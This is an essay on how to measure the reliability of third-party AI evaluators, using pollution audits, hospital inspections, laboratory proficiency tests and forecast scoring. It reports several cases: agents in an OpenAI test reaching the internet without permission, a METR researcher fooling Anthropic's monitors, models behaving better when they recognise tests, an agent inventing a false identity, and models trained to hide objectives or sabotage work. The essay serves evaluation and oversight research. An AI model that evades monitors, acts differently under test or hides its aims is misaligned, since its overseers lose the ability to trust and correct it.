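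The most important question was how OpenAI monitored its own experiments. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An embedded evaluator might have pushed for one, though OpenAI's own staff had seen these signals without grasping their importance.

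In the spring, a researcher from METR, an outside evaluator, spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost at once. If later events prove that conclusion wrong, it would be fair to count it against METR.

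On the published evidence, the Hugging Face incident mostly reflected a question that third-party evaluators had not asked, and only in small part a failed evaluation. But if evaluators are never responsible for anything outside their scope, the easiest way for them to keep a good record is to accept a narrow scope. A fair record would count an incident against an evaluator when the evaluator had assessed the relevant danger and reported no problem. It would list other incidents separately, as gaps in what developers had let anyone examine.

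Any such record also depends on someone disclosing the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that this incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis was therefore not meant to assess how OpenAI handled the signals in May and June, or why it took six more days to notice the attack.

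### Anthropic's August risk report

Better information can expose a poor assessment before anyone is harmed. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

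According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

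By that indicator, the public statement was literally true, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. For October, METR itself estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Nobody could tell from such evidence whether the true factor was above or below two. Anthropic mainly understated the chance that it had already crossed its threshold, a possibility METR considered plausible.

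METR had noticed a related weakness six months earlier. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but it found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had happened since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

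METR also objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large acceleration of AI research before full automation. This objection looked well founded by November, when METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. A record of METR's verdicts alone would not show this foresight, because METR called the catastrophic risk low both times. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues does not belong in the comparison because it covered a different section of the August report.

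METR's November conclusions are open to the objection that it was effectively judging its own work, partly with evidence that Anthropic redacted. They have some support from Anthropic's side. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

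### Grading evaluators on forecasts

An evaluator's judgement would be easier to check if it stated probabilities for specific later events. Readers could then grade it with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, two evaluators forecast what will happen within six months of a model's release.

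| Event | Happened? | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a way round the main safeguards | Yes | 70% | 10% |
| The developer revises its risk rating | No | 20% | 10% |
| Other testers find a dangerous capability the report missed | No | 10% | 10% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.05** | **0.28** |

Evaluator A's score is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.05. Evaluator B, who was reassuring about everything, did worse than someone who said 50% each time.

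The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. An evaluator who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25.

Forecasts help with the shortage of data. If an evaluator answered 20 questions about each of ten releases, readers would have 200 graded answers instead of ten passes or failures, although answers about the same model would tend to be right or wrong together. With only a few questions, scores depend mostly on luck. If nobody had found a way around the safeguards in the example above, Evaluator B would have scored 0.01 and Evaluator A 0.18.

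The acceleration at Anthropic shows how carefully evaluators would have to write the questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That looks badly wrong against METR's central estimate of about two, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 either. Nobody can score Greenblatt's range as Mowshowitz reports it, because it has no probability attached. A yes-or-no question would have needed care too. Suppose someone had been asked in August whether Anthropic would meet its threshold by mid-November. They could have said no because current models would fall short, and been marked wrong because Anthropic counted its expectations of future models.

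Evaluators could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so a comparison is fair only if they all answer the same ones. Public trends alone may be enough to make a good forecast, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the evaluation was good. Mowshowitz argues that people could have reached a result similar to METR's by extending Anthropic's own data on automation. A group of forecasters answering the same questions from public information would be a useful baseline. If the evaluator does no better than this group, even with an excellent score, its access has added little to its forecasts.

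Warnings are hard to score when the developer heeds them. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 60% chance of a serious incident if the developer releases a model unchanged. If the developer fixes the model first, nobody can check that estimate against what would have happened without the fix.

Scores are least informative about the disasters that matter most. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, an evaluator who says 0% will have a worse Brier score than one who says 1%, but by an average of only 0.0001 per forecast. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the catastrophe happened, but until then the two evaluators' scores would be almost the same.

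## Repeating the work: second evaluations and agreement

Later events can take years to expose a bad evaluation, and often never do. Within weeks, a second evaluator can give readers a result to compare with the first. Re-performance means that an independent party repeats the work to see whether it reaches the same result. For an AI evaluation, that means running the same tests on the same version of the model and scoring the answers by the same rules, without relying on the first evaluator's results.

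Several other checks also go by the name of replication, but they expose different errors.

| Check | What the second party does | What it can expose | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Studies the first evaluator's records | Conclusions that the records do not support | Whether the records are complete and genuine |
| Re-running the code | Runs the original scoring program on the original transcripts | Slips in calculation and misreported figures | Whether the program scores the right thing |
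| Re-performance | Collects new results by the same method | Invented or selected results, careless work and luck | Flaws in the method itself |
| Fresh evaluation | Chooses its own method for the same question | A conclusion that depends on the first method | Which of two conflicting answers is right |

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. Re-running the code would confirm the 98. Re-performance might give 85, if the first evaluator had run 300 requests and published the most favourable 100. A fresh evaluation that worded the requests more cleverly might get only 40 refusals, even if the first evaluator had been honest.

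### What re-measurement found in Gujarat

The best evidence that repeated work can expose bad audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of plant there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this system with the regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The system's rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

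But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore probably never took all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the audit in four ways:

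- A random draw decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and took the same samples at the same points.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

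Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants still under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen, and their pay did not depend on it. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they had no clients to please.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. They reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-measurements showed only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

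The cluster of results just under the limit was suspicious, but it could have had an innocent explanation. Plants might have cut their pollution only as much as the law required, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, the colleges would have found the same cluster, but they did not. If AI evaluators kept reporting results slightly below a developer's danger threshold, readers would likewise need a second measurement to know whether the evaluators had lowered the figures.

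A plant's emissions also vary from day to day, so a mismatch at one plant proves little. Random variation should cancel out over hundreds of readings, but the auditors' errors mostly favoured the plants. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but could not prepare for the colleges, so some of the gap may reflect lower emissions on audit days. That would not easily explain why so many readings fell in one narrow range.

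### What the reform changed, and which part deserves the credit

Under the new system, auditors' false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the share of particulate readings they reported as just under the limit fell from 73% to 39%. The colleges found only 14% of these auditors' plants in that range, so some false reporting continued.

Plants with reformed audits responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the largest cuts seem to have come from plants far above the limits. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for such plants. Part of the difference in average pollution comes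 from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The reformed plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance less often at the reformed plants. This makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. It also suggests that the extra income alone did not make auditors more honest, since they would then have reported more honestly everywhere.

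The evidence for two of the parts, the bonuses and the re-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But auditors had also just learned how the formula scored their first year's work, and more firms took part in the second year, so the bonuses may not explain the whole increase. Auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked another of their clients, which Duflo and colleagues treat as tentative evidence that re-checking works by itself.

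They expected the parts to reinforce one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and re-checks alone would give auditors only a weak reason to be accurate. A government that re-checked AI evaluations but let developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators should therefore not count on an 80% fall in false reports. There is much stronger support for using re-measurement to measure quality, because it exposed the false readings at plants where nothing else had changed.

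### Second inspections of hospitals

The United States regularly sends second inspectors to hospitals that a private accreditor has approved. State agencies do this for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal body that runs Medicare, and are supposed to arrive within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. CMS then calculates a "disparity rate" for each accreditor. The federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives an example. State inspectors visit 200 accredited facilities and find 60 of them in breach of at least one Medicare condition. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of the 60, so

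disparity rate = (60 − 22) ÷ 200 = 19%

In this example, the disparity rate is 19%, but the accreditor missed serious problems at 38 of the 60 facilities that had them, or 63%. The formula divides by all the facilities that the state visited, so the rate depends on how common problems are as well as on how good the accreditor is. If another accreditor's 200 facilities included only 20 in breach and it missed all 20, its disparity rate would be 10%, much better than the first accreditor's. Dividing by the number of facilities with problems would come closer to DeAngelo's definition of quality. The rate also ignores false alarms, because it counts only problems that the state found and the accreditor did not.

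According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, the accreditors missed problems with fire safety, infection control and patients' rights, but the greatest concern was the physical environment. This pattern is more useful than the overall rate because it shows accreditors where to look harder.

A hospital can change between the two visits, so the rule counts a problem only if it is reasonable to conclude that it existed at the first visit. CMS tried to avoid this difficulty by sending observers with the accreditor's team to grade its skill, knowledge and performance, instead of carrying out a second inspection. CMS reported to Congress that it made 30 such visits in the 2019 fiscal year, and it put the pilot on hold that August. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* describes the system after CMS resumed its checks in 2024, using both methods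 but with fewer observed visits than second inspections.

Observers see the same hospital on the same day, but the accreditor's team knows it is being watched and may work more carefully than usual. A second inspection tests work the accreditor did without knowing whether anyone would check it. CMS based its 2019 disparity rates on the observers' grades, so they are hard to compare with rates based on second inspections.

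### Food inspectors in pairs

The health department in King County, which includes Seattle, sent food inspectors to restaurants in pairs to see how consistently they recorded violations. Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, according to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). These inspectors were trained staff of one department applying the same health code, so AI evaluators with different training and no common code could easily disagree as often.

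In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Daniel Ho (2017) tested whether working in pairs would make inspectors more consistent. He randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague, taking turns to lead inspections while each scored the violations independently. Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections they had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%, and it appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

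The magazine Stanford Lawyer attributes the increase to inspectors who had seldom cited violations before. This makes it more likely that they had been overlooking or excusing real problems than that everyone had become fussier. But nobody had an independent list of the true violations, so some of the new consistency may have come from inspectors adopting one another's habits, including bad ones.

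### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools to select people for hiring or promotion to have those tools audited for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, judged the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

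The New York State comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance with Local Law 144, whereas the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish a bias audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

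A gap of 17 to one is too large to be explained by small differences of judgement, even if some of the 17 are false alarms. Rechecking cases that the first reviewer passed is useful, because an overseer who had looked only at the city's one finding would have learned almost nothing. But the comptroller was checking whether the city had enforced the law and did not repeat the bias audits, so his work cannot show whether the hiring tools were fair.

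### When several AI institutes ran the same tests

Government AI institutes have compared their testing in three joint exercises. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public test questions.

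| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was still more than six points lower. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. Aligning these cut the error rate in Singapore's result from 10.1% to 3.8%.

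The reading scores differed because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The teams had agreed on this difference to see its effect, so none of the scores was a mistake. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users will experience might prefer the lower scores, while someone worried about the most a model can do should prefer the highest.

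The British and American results had margins of error of less than one point, but they differed by more than nine points on the reading test. Such margins cover only the chance variation within one team's procedure. A reader with only one institute's report could not have known how much the score depended on choices that another competent team would have made differently.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. In one part, Singapore ran all the main tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages.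 Two AI models and human graders from the participating institutes then judged the transcripts. They all graded the same behaviour, so any disagreement came from the graders.

The first AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the second on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, if an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while the AI graders sometimes passed it. The humans also disagreed with each other about whether some tasks were harmful at all, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. They needed to settle such cases before grading began, because reading a transcript carefully can't resolve a disagreement about the rules.

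In the other part of the exercise, institutes from Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two models on cybersecurity problems. They started with a common set-up, with ten attempts at each problem and the same tools and computing budget, then changed one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or the tools had no significant effect, but making the output more random clearly lowered one model's success rate. In the first exercise, though, a change of instructions probably accounted for much of the difference of more than nine points. A small difference in method may therefore affect the results of one test even if it had no effect on another.

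Chance alone can also make two honest evaluators disagree. On 57% of the 79 problems in the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two evaluators who each ran the model once per problem could easily get different results on many of them. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a second evaluator would gain little from running ten attempts instead of five.

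### Correcting agreement for chance

Two evaluators who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks carefully. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two evaluators each judge the same 100 models.

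| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 |

When two evaluators each pass 90 of 100 models and agree on 90 verdicts, much of that agreement could be due to chance. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have passed a model 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have failed it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed 82% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

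Seah and colleagues report disagreement without correcting for chance. Their human graders passed agents on roughly 35% of tasks. If an AI grader had passed the same share and disagreed with the humans on 25% of tasks, chance agreement would have been about 55% and kappa about 0.45. The actual AI graders passed more, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 75% agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds.

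Kappa also depends on what share of the models have problems. Suppose the evaluators in the table had agreed on 45 passes and 45 failures and disagreed on the other ten models. They would still agree on 90% of models, but kappa would be 0.80. Evaluators who mostly see safe models can therefore have a low kappa without being less careful, so it is unfair to compare the kappas of pairs of evaluators who judged different sets of models. A report should give the full table so that readers can calculate both figures. With only five or six models in common, as is likely for frontier AI, one changed verdict could change kappa a lot.

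### Estimating what both evaluators missed

When two evaluators list specific problems instead of giving one verdict, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many problems neither found. Biologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose that Evaluator A finds 12 problems in a model and Evaluator B finds 10, with 6 in common. B found half of A's problems. If B finds half of all problems, and that half amounts to 10, there must be about 20:

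estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Evaluators A and B together found 16 different problems (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain unseen. The calculation also estimates each evaluator's chance of finding a problem, 60% for A and 50% for B, without needing a full list of the problems.

With numbers this small, the estimate is unstable. If the evaluators had found four problems in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 unseen. If they had found eight in common, it would be 15, with one unseen. The result can change just as much depending on how strictly someone judges whether two differently worded findings describe the same problem.

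False alarms raise the estimate. If two of A's unshared problems and one of B's were not real, the estimated total would fall to 15 (10 × 9 ÷ 6) and the number of unseen problems to two. Dividing the work also raises the estimate, because evaluators who search different areas will find few of the same problems however thorough they are, so the formula makes sense only when both evaluators search the same areas.

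The estimate also assumes that the searches are independent, so that B is no more likely to find a problem because A found it. This assumption usually fails in a way that makes the estimate too low, because some problems are easy for every evaluator to find and others are hard for every evaluator to find. Suppose the model has 20 problems that current tools can detect and 20 that they cannot. The evaluators could still find 12 and 10 problems, with 6 in common, and would again estimate a total of 20, but 24 problems would remain unseen, not 4. The estimate of unseen problems is therefore best read as the number of further problems that similar evaluators might find.

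### Why two evaluators can agree and both be wrong

The value of a second clean report likewise depends on how different the evaluators are. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of which have a serious problem, a clean report from the strong evaluator leaves a 9% chance of a problem. A second clean report, from an equally strong and fully independent evaluator, reduces this to under 4%. If the second evaluator misses exactly the same problems and raises the same false alarms as the first, the chance remains 9%.

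In a more realistic, intermediate case, a fifth of the serious problems can't be detected with either evaluator's tools, and the evaluators work independently on the rest. Two clean reports then leave about a 6% chance that a serious problem went undetected. Three more clean reports from evaluators with the same blind spot would leave it at about 6%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from problems that none of them can detect.

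The joint exercises contain small examples of shared errors. In one fraud task, an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The humans classed the request as malicious, but the AI graders classed it as benign. An evaluator who used one AI grader to check the other would have seen agreement and concluded the grade was sound.

Faulty tests can produce the same false agreement. One cybersecurity problem required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. Another evaluator using that environment would probably have reported the same failures and taken them to confirm that the models lacked the skill. In a different problem, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the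 other's, although a more capable model might have worked around many of them.

Test recognition is a harder blind spot to remove because the model causes it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will see about five cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 0.5%. A second evaluator with similar tests will see about the same. They will agree closely on a rate that is a twentieth of the true one, and more runs will make them more confident in it. Plants in Gujarat could prepare for the auditor in a similar way, but the colleges could turn up unannounced. An AI evaluator can't surprise a model with a test it recognises, even if the developer doesn't know about the test.

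Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In the third joint exercise, one agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It may have complied only because it thought nothing was real. The testers noticed at least seven cases in English in which agents seemed to know they were in a simulation. They recommended more realistic tasks and tools, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later joint exercise designed with that aim.

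More realistic tests help, but a second evaluator adds most by using evidence that the model's awareness of tests can't distort in the same way. This could be records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use inside the company, or signs in its internal workings that it had recognised the test. If this evaluator reaches the same conclusion as one who relied on prompts, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement between two evaluators who sent similar prompts. Planted faults can show directly whether both evaluators miss the same things.

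Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. If two evaluators answer the same question about the same model and reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong, and comparing their transcripts will often show why, as it did for the mathematics scores. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing would be a mistake, because an evaluator who expected a bonus for matching a colleague could do best by guessing what the colleague would say. In Gujarat, however, the bonus encouraged accurate reporting because the colleges took physical measurements and had no reason to copy the auditors.

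### Cost, access and confidentiality

Repeating an entire evaluation could nearly double its cost, which Brundage and colleagues put at $300,000 or more even for the lightest kind of AI audit. The regulator in Gujarat needed to re-check only a fifth of readings. A random fifth can be enough in AI too, as long as the evaluator does not know in advance which tests someone will repeat. If an evaluator misreported five of its 50 tests, repeating ten at random would have a 69% chance of including at least one of them. Whoever repeats the tests would still have to run each one enough times to tell misreporting from random variation.

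Evaluators can also save money by repeating only the most important tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute recommends first deciding which results would change someone's next step, and running light tests before deeper ones. By that standard, a second team should start with the results that support a decision to release a model, especially favourable ones, since neither the developer nor the evaluator has much reason to question them.

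Access is a more serious obstacle than money. The institutes ran the mathematics and cybersecurity tests on models that anyone can download and keep, so every team could test the same one. Only the developer can provide a closed frontier model, and it may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a second evaluator starts. To make a repeat possible, developers would have to keep a frozen copy, with the surrounding software and settings, and let the second team use it on the same terms as the first. The current pilots will provide little evidence about whether evaluators agree. OpenAI has given its four embedded assessors largely separate questions, which lets them examine more issues but leaves few results that two of them could compare.

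UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that evaluators should report their methods and choices. In February 2026, the members were less certain about what evaluators should keep secret. By July, their guidance for third-party evaluators covered both the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them, the two places where the mathematics scores had gone wrong. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons or working methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

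Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and repeating the test may then measure memory instead of ability. Sharing the material with a second evaluator in confidence can avoid both problems. Readers would then know that someone had repeated the work, even if they could not repeat it themselves.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to allow and encourage evaluators to report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's own staff. Without that freedom, published agreement rates could be badly misleading. Suppose two evaluators disagree in four cases out of ten, and the developer blocks publication of three of those four comparisons. Readers would see seven comparisons with one disagreement, and would think the evaluators agreed 86% of the time instead of 60%.

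## Testing evaluators on planted faults

Two evaluators who agree that a model is sound may both have missed the same problem, and nobody can count the misses without a full list of the model's problems. A tester can create such a list by planting the problems. The tester trains a model to have a known fault, gives it to the evaluator and checks whether the evaluator's report describes the fault. An evaluator that finds 14 of 20 planted faults has an estimated 70% chance of finding a fault of that kind. No other measure estimates the finding half of DeAngelo's definition so directly. Planting faults usually doesn't measure the reporting half, because an evaluator that knows it is being tested has no reason to withhold what it finds.

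### How laboratories do it

Medical, forensic and food laboratories have taken tests like this, called proficiency tests, for decades. An organiser sends the same or similar samples to several laboratories and scores their answers against criteria it set in advance. *Interlaboratory Comparative Tests in Ready-Mixed Concrete Quality Assessment* says the international standard ISO/IEC 17043 requires this.

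A Polish programme tests whether laboratories can find *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm that people catch from infected meat. *Results of Proficiency Testing for Trichinella in Poland, 2015–2019* reports that between 365 and 394 laboratories a year each received four samples, one with no larvae and the others with one, three and five. A single larva is at the limit of what the method can detect, so the organisers could see where a laboratory's performance began to fail. The sample with no larvae would let them identify a laboratory that reported larvae in every sample.

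In its *Organic Blind Sample Project*, the US Geological Survey publishes misses and false alarms separately for each substance. In one set of results, its tests missed the antiviral drug acyclovir in 7 of 35 samples that contained it and reported it in 16 of 47 samples that did not. For amphetamine, they made no errors in 86 samples. Counting only misses would suggest that the acyclovir test worked 80% of the time and would leave out the false alarms in a third of the samples without the drug.

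*CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* reports on 150 laboratories that test for inherited disorders. Across four kinds of test, their analytic sensitivity (roughly, how often they detected the abnormality) ranged from 88% to 93%, and their clinical sensitivity, which depends on interpreting the result correctly, ranged from 82% to 91%. The laboratories did worse when the signs were subtle, and a minority of them made most of the errors. An average score for AI evaluators could similarly hide a few bad ones.

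### Announced tests and blind ones

Most laboratories know when a sample is a test. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared how up to 42 certified American laboratories performed on blood samples sent openly as a test and on samples disguised as specimens from ordinary patients. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories' results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

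In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse when they did not know they were being tested. Seven would have failed overall on the disguised samples but passed on the announced ones. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter clinically, but anyone who chose a laboratory by its announced results could not have identified those seven.

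Such a gap can arise without cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, even though it measures ordinary samples only once. Anecdotally, some laboratories also recalibrate their instruments and stop other work until the test is over. If random, normally distributed errors put 17.7% of single measurements outside the acceptable range, averaging two measurements of each sample would reduce that to about 5.6%, close to the announced result in the blood lead study.

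Drug testing provides similar evidence. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that announced tests of American drug-screening laboratories usually showed 90% to 95% accuracy. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) compared announced and blind samples at 50 volunteer laboratories. The laboratories appeared to miss drugs more often in the blind samples, though the researchers had serious difficulty running the blind part of the study.

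A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that blind tests can become routine. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invented cases, with fictitious suspects and police paperwork, and added them to the normal workload. Analysts completed 901 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory judged all 901 satisfactory. These results suggest that the analysts handle cases of this difficulty well, but they cannot distinguish good analysts from mediocre ones because everyone passed. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that scholars have long complained that forensic proficiency tests are too easy.

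### Auditing games

AI researchers call their version of the planted-fault test an auditing game. Marks and colleagues described the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

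The teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal workings and search its training data, among other methods. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and the team without them failed. One failure is weak evidence, since that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. But if access to the data did make the difference, an outside evaluator without it would be at much the same disadvantage.

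People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used AI agents, which can start over each time. A single agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and for searching the training data were key to winning, which supports the explanation for the human team's failure. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate their ability.

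Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closer to testing an audit that a developer relies on. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

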